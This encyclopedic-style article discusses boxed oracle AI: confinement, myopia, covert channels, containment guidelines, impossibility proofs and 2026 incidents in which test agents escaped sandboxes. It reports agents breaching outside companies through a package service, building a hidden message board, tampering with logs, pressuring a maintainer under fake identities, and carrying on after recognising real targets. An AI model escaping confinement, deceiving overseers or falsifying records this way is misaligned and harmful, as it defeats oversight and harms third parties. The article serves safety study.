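# Boxed oracle AI: how confinement limits the harm a misaligned system can do, and where it fails

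## What a boxed oracle is and what the box is for

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), an oracle is an AI system whose only permitted action is answering questions. It does not send email, place orders or run machinery. A box is the set of physical, software and procedural barriers that stop a system from affecting the world except through approved outputs. Writers also call it confinement, containment or a sandbox. A boxed oracle is a system under both restrictions. The *Oracle AI* entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, credits the name "oracle AI" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

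The boxed oracle proposal concerns systems far more capable than a person, but some ordinary software already has the same basic structure. A computer algebra program takes an integral and prints a solution, and it affects the world only through the mathematician who reads it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) uses such software to look for concrete versions of the problems that a much stronger oracle would raise.

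Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, consider such a restriction because a superintelligent system, one well above human ability, would have great power to direct the future and might have the wrong goals. Getting the goals right has proved harder than expected, so they ask how much safety developers could gain by restricting what the system does.

### The machine and the room

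Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the oracle runs on one physical machine, that its keepers can easily shut it down and reset it, and that its background knowledge sits in a module it can read but not alter. With one machine, there is only one place to confine. A reset erases whatever the system has learned about the people who question it, and the read-only module prevents it from leaving notes there for a later copy of itself. Current language models fit this design poorly, because a company runs many copies of one model at once and the model's knowledge of chemistry or history is stored in the same trained numbers that produce its answers.

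*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a later design, in which the computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system at or above human level across a wide range of tasks.) The system acts only by printing text of limited length on a screen. The operator types back a reply and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that grades the system's work. No information leaves the room while the door is closed, and the episode ends when the operator walks out. Cohen and colleagues include a person to grade the work rather than to guard the system, because some tasks, such as proposing a good research agenda, have no automatic marking scheme.

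An episode is one question-and-answer cycle, which ends when the system's reward is fixed. In the sealed room, a cycle may include several exchanges. If a water company asks an oracle which mains will probably burst this winter, the episode consists of the question, the answer and the engineer's score for the answer. A system is myopic if it pursues reward only in the current episode. A myopic oracle would try to get a good score for this winter's list, while one that also pursued later reward might leave off a main it was unsure about, if a burst there would lead the company to rely on the oracle more next year.

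The length of an episode depends on how the oracle's answer is graded. If the engineer grades the list on how plausible it looks, the episode ends within the hour. If the grade depends on which mains burst, the episode stays open until spring, and events outside the room can affect the reward until then. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an oracle that picks a stock and receives its reward only after a week of trading. The sealed room rules out that kind of grading because every reward has to be settled before the door opens.

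### Errors in the goal

Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its makers want it to pursue. The water company wants a true ranking of its mains. If training has produced a system that pursues high marks from the engineer instead, the two goals conflict whenever a false answer would please the engineer more. Minor misalignment is a small error in a goal that is otherwise as intended. For example, an oracle might rank the mains honestly but lean slightly towards pipes under quiet streets, because repair crews reached those first and the training data confirmed them sooner. The misalignment is more than minor if the system pursues computing hardware and ranks pipes only to stay switched on, because its makers never intended that goal.

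A malicious plan is a course of action by which a system would gain power or resources, or do harm, against its makers' wishes. A system can arrive at such a plan without being hostile. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists goals that many systems would share as steps towards whatever else they pursue: improving themselves, preserving themselves and their goals, and acquiring resources. For example, more sensors, more computing time and a network connection would help with almost any ranking of water mains.

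Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied this point to oracles in an essay that LessWrong summarises. He argued that very few of the things a system could believe are correct, so a system with correct beliefs must have some way of selecting them. Selecting them amounts to a goal, and more computing power helps achieve it. At the extreme, an oracle would turn all the matter outside its box into computers to improve its answers. The argument is a good reply to the view that a question-answerer is harmless by nature, but it doesn't show how strongly a system would seek resources if it had an hour to answer and got no credit afterwards.

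There are two kinds of precaution. Capability control is meant to make a system safe by limiting what it can do, as when the water company cuts the network cable or restricts the oracle to picking a main from a printed list. Motivational control is meant to do so by shaping what the system wants, as when the company trains the oracle so that only an accurate list earns reward. The box is a form of capability control, and myopia is a form of motivational control.

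A small model from Armstrong and O'Rourke shows why isolating the machine is not enough. After each question, the oracle chooses one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. The outputs o₁ to oₙ are ordinary answers, which end the episode. The output e is a message that eventually gets the oracle released, and release carries the highest possible reward. A capable system that maximises reward will choose e however well it is isolated, because e is an answer and the box lets answers through. Capability control can remove e from the set, as with a low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list of permitted answers. Motivational control can leave e available but remove the reward for choosing it, as with a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only in the rare cases where nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst about the oracle's abilities,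 so the existence of a message like e is a premise of the model, not a finding about real readers.

### The case for a larger target

A 2022 forum post, *An AI-in-a-box success model*, makes an optimistic case for confinement. It argues that building a safe oracle is easier than building an AGI that is safe when free, because more kinds of AGI seem to be safe as oracles. A system that would behave well when free would presumably also behave well in a box. The post proposes two kinds of system that would be safe only in a box, myopic agents and "reversely-aligned" agents. Reversely-aligned agents need not be friendly in general, but they strongly prefer their human operators staying in power to another AI taking over, and they will not run significant risks to gain power themselves.

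A larger target helps only if training is likely to hit it, and the post also argues that myopia should be easier to train than good values. A developer can measure reward in the current episode directly. Human values are complex, and any measurable stand-in for them tends to diverge from them once a system optimises hard for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. The argument is plausible, but a developer also has to know whether the training worked, and one reader replied under the post that no known method could verify or enforce myopia of any kind.

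Luke Muehlhauser disagrees more sharply in a taxonomy based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, which LessWrong's entry also reports. He argues that an oracle with goals is never causally isolated, because questions go in and answers come out. If it is intelligent enough to have a deep impact through those channels alone, it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human goals. Making such an oracle safe would then be no easier than building a friendly AI, because its makers would need a full specification of human values, and anyone who had one could build the friendly AI directly.

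According to the taxonomy, nobody can trust a system that could have a deep impact through its answers unless its goals match ours. But the post's argument depends on there being goals, such as getting a good mark within the hour, that such an impact would do little to serve. More systems are safe as oracles than as free agents if developers can produce one with goals like that, but the taxonomy's conclusion still applies if training produces a system that only looks myopic.

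### How the arrangement could go wrong

The post names three risks. The oracle may persuade a gatekeeper, a person who reads its answers and could release it or give it more access. It may escape by technical means, such as hacking or generating radio waves that reach someone outside. Or it may stay in the box and manipulate its gatekeepers with answers that look good but lead them into a situation where escape is easier.

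*How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, another forum post from 2022, discusses persuasion in a laboratory where researchers are still working on an incompletely aligned system. It identifies deception of those researchers as probably the biggest way for containment to fail. It concludes that each additional researcher or tool for inspecting the system's internals opens another channel through which the system can influence people, so more oversight can reduce safety overall.

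*An AI-in-a-box success model* treats persuasion and technical escape as serious but manageable if operators accept some drawbacks. Its precautions include shorter answers, less information about the operators, frequent restarts from a clean copy, and a shielded machine with no network connection. The author considers manipulation through good-looking answers the most devastating risk, although people raise it much less often. For example, the water company's oracle might recommend installing live pressure sensors on every main and wiring them straight to the machine. This is sound engineering, but it would give the system its first connection to the outside. Shielding doesn't prevent this kind of harm, because it comes through the answers the company wanted from the oracle.

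*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) describes a game in which a player receives private advice from a program that plays better than they do. The program may be helping the player or working against them. The player knows the odds of each but not which program they have, and a hostile program is likely enough that ignoring all the advice beats following all of it. It is an open question whether another policy would beat ignoring the advice, perhaps one that uses only the suggestions the player can check. The program cannot escape, so the only danger is advice that the player cannot fully assess. If the best policy turned out to be always ignoring the advice, that would be a bad sign for using a far more powerful oracle.

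### The central claim and the 2012 verdict

The defence of boxing in *An AI-in-a-box success model* rests on a claim about myopic oracles, which are systems that care only about reward in the current episode. According to the post, if training misses that target by a little, the outcome won't necessarily be wildly different from the intended one. The boxed system has limited power, which limits what a small error can lead to. The most malicious plans also use computation that could improve the current answer, so the components that score the system's candidate plans will likely score those plans lower.

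This claim has several parts, each of which can fail. The box has to hold. The answers must not give the system much power. The error has to have only a small effect on what the system does, which is different from being a small error in training. The system has to be myopic or close to it, and a malicious plan has to lose more reward within the episode than it gains. The parts also depend on one another. Once the box leaks, the system's power is no longer limited, and a plan to gather resources may gain more reward than it loses. The post offers no experiment or proof, and its wording is suitably cautious. Not all of the claim applies to a system with a foreign goal. The box might still restrain a system that pursues hardware, but such a system would not treat computation spent on escape as wasted.

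Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. Later writers have tended to emphasize one part of this conclusion or the other. LessWrong reports that oracles are probably safer than free AGIs, while Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, cite the same article for the view that isolation offers little guarantee if the AI is misaligned with its users. Both readings are fair, because an oracle can be safer than an unrestricted AI and still be unacceptably risky. Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, makes the contrast stronger, calling oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs but "not particularly safe", since people remain open to traps and social engineering and may become dependent on the machine. Turchin (2021), in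 *Catching Treacherous Turn*, treats confinement only as an additional measure that could stop some treacherous systems.

### Oracles and today's agents

Most current evidence about confinement comes from systems that are not oracles. Bengio and colleagues (2025) observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the leading companies concentrate on agents, which plan, act and pursue goals on their own across many kinds of task. A sandboxed agent may take many actions, such as writing and running programs, opening files and calling other software, and the sandbox determines which of them take effect. An oracle may only answer questions, and its answers take effect only if a person acts on them.

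Bengio and colleagues would prefer to build something closer to an oracle. Their "Scientist AI" combines a model of the world with a machine that answers questions about it. They intend it to be safe because it lacks agency, whereas a boxed oracle relies on confinement. The 2022 post is sceptical of this approach. It predicts that any system that searches powerfully for plans will be agentic, and gives the language model GPT-3 as an example of a system that does no such search and is too weak to be worth consulting. The example is dated because later language models answer far harder questions, although many of them also reason at length before replying.

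The difference between agents and oracles matters for what a guarantee about a box can cover. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software between an agent and outside systems, without examining the AI itself. That software must enforce its safety rules for every output the AI could emit. The method could cover a rule against deleting files outside one folder, for example, but not truthfulness or non-deception. That omission leaves out one hazard among several for an agent, but nearly all of the remaining hazard for an oracle whose box holds, because answers are the only thing the box lets out.

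Results from agents therefore apply only partly to oracles. The escapes of 2026 are good evidence of how barriers fail in practice, but an agent that can run code has many more possible ways to escape than a system that can only print text. Knowing that an agent's sandbox held also does not help the water company decide whether to wire up those sensors.

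## Isolating the machine: what it stops and how it failed in 2026

Developers can isolate a machine in several ways, each of which closes a different route to the outside world. The simplest is to give the water company's oracle no manipulators, meaning no robot arm, no control over valves or pumps, and no account that can place orders. But a machine without manipulators may still have a network cable, through which the system could reach any computer on the same network, including one that runs the pumps.

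An air-gapped machine has no network connection, so staff carry data in and read answers off a screen. It still gives off signals, because every computer emits radio waves, heat and sound and draws a varying amount of power. Physical shielding, such as a metal enclosure and a filtered power supply, weakens those signals until equipment outside can no longer pick them up. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) mention speculation that a very capable system could turn ordinary components into a radio. They concede such attacks may seem unlikely and worry more about flaws in everyday security software.

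A software sandbox runs the system in a simulated machine or behind permission checks, so that the system can use only the files and programs its developers have provided. This protects the rest of the computer, including the software that records what the system does. Restricted network access is the loosest arrangement. The machine stays online, but filters allow traffic only to approved destinations, such as a server that supplies software packages. Developers choose this arrangement when the system needs something from outside to do its work.

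The physical layers are easier to check than the software layers because they work by removing connections. An engineer can check an air gap by tracing the cables and taking out the wireless card. A filter works only if the code is right, so she has to correctly assess every rule in it and every program reachable at an approved address.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general problem in 1973 and called it the confinement problem. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data, such as a tax calculator on a company's accounts, and wants to be sure that the program passes nothing to its author. The program could leak data through channels meant to carry information, such as shared files or the bill that the author receives for the program's use. It could also leak data through a covert channel, a path that nobody intended to carry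 information. Lampson's example was the program's effect on how busy a shared computer is.

An oracle might itself send or receive messages that bypass its keepers. Even if the keepers list the outputs they approve, they cannot list every effect that a running computer has on its surroundings. Shielding and the sealed room that Cohen and colleagues propose both reduce the number of effects that reach the outside. Whether anyone could close every covert channel is a theoretical question, and the failures of 2026 did not depend on the answer.

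Lampson also proposed rules for a confined program. The strictest forbids it to call any other program, which rules out a lot of useful work. A weaker rule lets it call programs that are either trusted or also confined. This works only if the trusted programs are in fact trustworthy, and in 2026 OpenAI trusted one that its agents were able to subvert.

### Simple barriers, and several of them

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised in 2012 that the barriers around an oracle should be simple and inert rather than clever. A concrete wall does the same thing whatever the system does. A program that filters the system's traffic responds to what the system sends, so a capable system can try one input after another until the program does something its designers did not foresee.

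Babcock and colleagues found support for this caution in a public database of security flaws. Every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested that many more remained. They thought people could probably fix all the flaws that a person can easily find, but they saw no reason to expect any of the products to withstand a system smarter than people.

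An air gap avoids most of these flaws, but Babcock and colleagues did not think it was enough for a laboratory that wants to test a system. It does not protect the tests, the monitoring software or the hardware. An unsafe system that can falsify its test results could appear safe, and a system that can alter its hardware could leave something behind that survives a reset.

Their main recommendation was therefore to combine several barriers of different kinds with software that detects intrusions, so that a bug in one barrier would not compromise the whole container. The barriers should differ so that they are less likely to share a flaw. Suppose a system has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of three barriers. Its chance of getting past all three is one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) if they fail independently, but still one in ten if a single flaw opens all three.

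The guidelines also cover what happens inside the container. Bostrom had suggested tripwires, monitors that shut a system down when it seems to be behaving dangerously. Babcock and colleagues pointed out that a system in full control of its hardware might remove them, so they wanted internal boundaries to stop it from disabling the tripwires or learning what they were. They also urged developers to decide which information to keep from the system, and to look for ways it could get messages to untrained staff. Their scheme has light, medium and heavy levels of containment, and at the heavy level the system should be unable to send any message complex enough to manipulate its reader.

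Security of this kind is inconvenient, and Babcock and colleagues treated that as a risk in its own right, because a researcher may break something critical to get round a container that hinders the work. They regarded containment as a tool for testing systems until developers could build ones that did not need it, and they doubted that developers would succeed at the first attempt.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

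In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software weakness into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data held on the target. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have had no solution. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the attack.

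Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The sandboxes could reach a service on OpenAI's network that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. The agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service.

OpenAI had also left off many of the protections it gives its customers. It turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It also left out its standard safety instructions and its automatic review of risky actions. It had software for monitoring the models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests.

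The failure took about two months to develop. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. OpenAI's longer technical report describes a second missed chance: a security alert on 27 June led responders to the same activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

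METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a contractor into OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a message board that one of them had improvised on the package service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The board was close to what Lampson called a covert channel, because OpenAI had built the service to deliver software and had meant to keep the agents apart.

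OpenAI describes the attack largely as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but METR found that it seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

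METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public material, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it marks. METR and OpenAI agree that the attack grew out of attempts to score well on an assigned task. A system can therefore have a use for a way out of its box even if it cares about nothing beyond its current task. OpenAI adds that some agents drifted away from their own tasks and gathered access and credentials for the group.

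The agents also tried to falsify the record. METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. Even if OpenAI is right, the attempts support the warning that a laboratory has to protect its tests and monitors as well as its network connection.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several internal systems. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

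Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered its decisive alert only on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion ended. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

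OpenAI then shut down the test, locked away the research model and removed the package service from the environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control. Models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, must also have their written reasoning monitored when they use tools in training or testing. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

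OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI produced both results after the breach, when it knew what to look for, so they are weaker evidence about a new kind of attack.

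### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's instructions said that everything was a simulation and that there was no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular, which provided the test environment. The models had their usual safety training, but Anthropic had not applied the classifiers and monitoring it uses on public models.

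The most serious harm came from Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, it broke into the systems of a real company whose website shared the fictional target's name. It extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

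The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had detected the activity. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day the review found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since promised wider monitoring of test runs and closer checks on the companies that supply its test environments.

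Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models used an open connection and had reason to think that their targets were part of the exercise. That is fair for much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in all four runs the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. Mythos 5 is also an awkward case, because it wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the internet it could see was fake.

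In this incident, both companies relied on a confinement barrier that did not exist, and neither had checked. The incident involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A trial of a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss a problem that rare, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should still expect several cases.

### The UK institute's 19 actions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was comparing two simulated networks on which agents solve cybersecurity challenges, and it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. The agents needed the internet to download tools, and AISI wanted them to work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

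In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

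AISI traces the behaviour partly to its own set-up. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went outside its scope, and AISI had not told the agents to leave real people and systems alone. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the runs as they happened. General security monitoring caught it on 28 July by flagging data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It is now adding live monitoring and finer controls on network traffic, and staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

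As AISI stresses, no agent escaped the sandbox that separated the agents from the institute's other systems. But this is little evidence of the sandbox's strength, since none of the agents tried to break out, and with open internet access they had no need to. The caution of people outside the institute did most to limit the damage, and AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow.

### What the failures say about an oracle's box

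All three laboratories were testing agents, which have more ways out than an oracle does. An oracle without a package service or an internet connection would have none of the routes the agents took in 2026. The incidents are therefore evidence about isolation as companies practise it, and they do not show that an air gap around an oracle would fail.

Only the OpenAI case involved a sustained attack on a barrier, and one episode shows how an opening can defeat a barrier that works. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to go online. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent bypassed them through the package service, which had its own connection. Under Lampson's weaker rule, OpenAI should have confined that service as tightly as the agents. The 2012 advice suggests the simpler remedy of having no such service.

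The operators' behavior is more directly relevant to oracles. OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the test continue. Anthropic and its partner each misunderstood their own network. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved. An air-gapped oracle would also need operators like these to install updates, load new data and repair the machine, and during each job they could connect something that should stay unconnected. Commercial pressure would create more occasions for this.

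Size also makes isolation harder. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pictured one machine, whose cables are easy to trace. A current model may need many machines, with shared storage and software to manage them. An air gap would then have to surround the whole installation, and a system that broke out of one computer would find others inside the gap.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) assesses other people's arguments on that question. He is highly critical of OpenAI's security team, which he says did nothing when a colleague's group saw an agent posting messages in May and, after the July crash, rebuilt the service without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Green also thinks the known incidents may be a small part of the total, since outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity on public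 websites.

Lapses like these explain only part of the attack, so a defender of sandboxing cannot dismiss it as evidence only about badly kept sandboxes. The agents escaped through flaws that OpenAI did not know about and so could not have patched, and then broke into Hugging Face. They used the unpatched flaw a week later, on 19 July, to take over OpenAI's own cluster. A firmer response in May or June might have prevented the whole attack, but that would have been a success for monitoring and the people who act on it rather than for sandboxing.

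A better version of the reply is that OpenAI's agents faced too few independent barriers. OpenAI now agrees, and in its technical report it advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust. Babcock and colleagues had recommended much the same nine years earlier. The new controls, which OpenAI announced in August, are still unproven. Green notes that in late September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent had reached a chatbot outside the network.

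On this evidence, sandboxing alone is not sufficient for capable agents that need connections to work, because they can attack any connection and have found flaws that their operators missed. The case for isolating an oracle is stronger, since it can work with almost no connections. OpenAI had to rely on correct code, but an oracle's operators can rely on missing cables, provided they check that the cables are missing and keep them that way.

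## Whether perfect containment is possible in principle

The failures of 2026 came from particular flaws and lapses, which better engineers might have avoided. Two arguments suggest that even perfect engineering would not make containment complete, one from the mathematics of computation and the other from the fact that people have to look at a system to get any use out of it.

### The harming problem

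Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base the mathematical argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) on the halting problem, the problem of deciding from a program's code and input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this correctly for every program and input.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D) that returns TRUE if running program R on input D would harm people, and FALSE otherwise. For a superintelligent machine, D would be the state of the world. Harm must give the right answer in finite time for every R and D, without letting R affect the outside world. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE.

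Suppose that someone had written Harm. Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step cannot hurt anyone, because T runs in isolation. The second step happens only if the first one finishes. Therefore:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

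Anyone who had Harm, a procedure that decides whether any program is harmful, could use it to solve the halting problem. HaltHarm runs a program T and does harm only if T stops, so checking whether HaltHarm is harmful would show whether T stops. Turing proved that no method solves the halting problem for every program, so Harm cannot exist. Suppose T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. To judge that version of HaltHarm, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

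The theorem is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input and would have at least one way to harm people. Predicting whether the machine will do harm is then as hard as predicting this for every program. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. No algorithm can do both in every case, so they conclude that containment is incomputable.

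### What the theorem leaves open

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied the following month. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the proof to Henry Gordon Rice. In 1953 he showed that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

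The impossibility theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, whose behaviour is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. The water company needs to know about only one oracle, and the impossibility theorem does not rule out a proof about it.

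Alfonseca and colleagues accept part of this. In their 2016 preprint of the same title, they called containment impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they narrowed the claim to "total containment". They added that some programs are predictable, and that in the best case developers would face an arbitrarily small but never zero error rate. The Max Planck Society's public version, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is less careful. In it, team member Iyad Rahwan describes the containment algorithm as unusable.

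They illustrated the problem by comparing containment to identifying a busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. When they wrote, nobody had identified the busy beaver among programs with five internal states, because about 40 of these programs seemed to run forever but had not been proved to. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, 2025) settled the question with a computer-checked proof, and several of the programs needed separate work from different contributors. People can therefore prove whether particular programs halt even though no general method exists, but this proof took a large effort for programs far simpler than any modern AI system.

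The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that rejects some safe programs but never approves a harmful one. Such a checker would approve a program only if it could prove the program safe. It could reject HaltHarm because the code calls HarmHumans(), without working out whether T halts. It would then also reject the harmless versions in which T runs forever. Compilers already use this approach. As *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains, type systems restrict the structure of programs so that particular properties become decidable, which sacrifices some flexibility.

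Such a checker does not meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, which requires the control strategy to allow everything harmless. A developer who cares mainly about safety can accept that, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs could be useful enough. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, has worked for restricted tasks such as train scheduling, but they expect a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change to need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input.

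The proof does not establish that a useful machine needs to run arbitrary programs. CSER argues that a machine can be highly capable without doing so. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any computation, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to do. CSER concedes that a system may be predictable in principle and still too complex to predict in practice.

An oracle is easier to restrict than the machine Alfonseca and colleagues consider, because its operators can limit the length of each question and answer. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show why such limits matter. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always halts. A language model also halts if its developers cap the length of its output. If the input has L bits, a checker could in principle run the model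 on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and test whether each output is acceptable under a given rule.

The problem is then decidable, but there are far too many possible inputs to test. A question of 125 characters takes up about 1,000 bits, which allows roughly 10³⁰¹ different inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building a system from components and operations that preserve a proven property, instead of checking an arbitrary system afterwards. They also warn that an agent running in an open-ended loop is not guaranteed to halt unless developers cap the loop too. An oracle that gives one answer of limited length avoids this problem.

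Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that considering only finite systems does not solve the problem of verification. Checking one fixed system may take an impractical amount of computation, and no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems. Nor can any algorithm determine in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. This last result matters less for an oracle whose keepers restore the same copy after every question. If the water company retrained its oracle each year, it would need a new proof each time. None of these papers offers such a proof for a large language model, so the possibility of one is little practical help today.

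### Proofs about the barrier

Developers can also build barriers that do not depend on predicting harm. For example, they can leave out a network cable without computing Harm(R, D). A software barrier can work similarly if its developers prove that it enforces its rules whatever the confined program does.

A well-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and other resources. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation that developed seL4, put its size at 8,830 lines of C code. The developers proved that the code matches its specification and that, in a correctly configured system, one program cannot read or alter another's data without authorisation. According to the seL4 project, these properties allow critical software to run securely beside untrusted software.

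seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the guarantee. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts and be free of tampering. The main proof does not cover about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code, which must also be correct. Devices that access memory directly must be absent or work correctly, because they could overwrite the kernel. Operators must also configure the system correctly. If they give an untrusted program permission to alter the monitoring software, the kernel will allow it to do so.

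The proof that secrets do not leak also does not cover timing channels, a type of covert channel. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains how two programs with no shared memory can communicate through a processor's cache, which holds recently used data. One program changes what is in the cache, and the other measures how long its own work takes. To prevent this, the kernel can give each program a separate part of the cache, or clear the shared parts and wait a fixed time before switching programs.

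Many chips lack the instructions this requires. On the x86 and Arm platforms researchers tested, some timing channels were impossible to close. A research platform based on RISC-V, an open chip design, now has the missing features. Sison's group is working on a proof that seL4 can use them to prevent timing leaks. Sison also reports that the existing proofs do not establish everything a developer would expect from the kernel's manual.

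A timing channel needs a receiver. If an oracle has a machine to itself, the most obvious receiver is a person who notices how long each answer takes, and operators could remove that signal by releasing every answer at a set time. The kernel would not stop an oracle from exploiting a connection that operators had deliberately allowed, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service, or from giving a harmful answer through the approved output.

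### A simulated world with no leaks

The philosopher David Chalmers made the other argument in 2010. He considered boxing an AI by creating it inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out. Developers would observe its behaviour, then decide whether to give it access to the real world.

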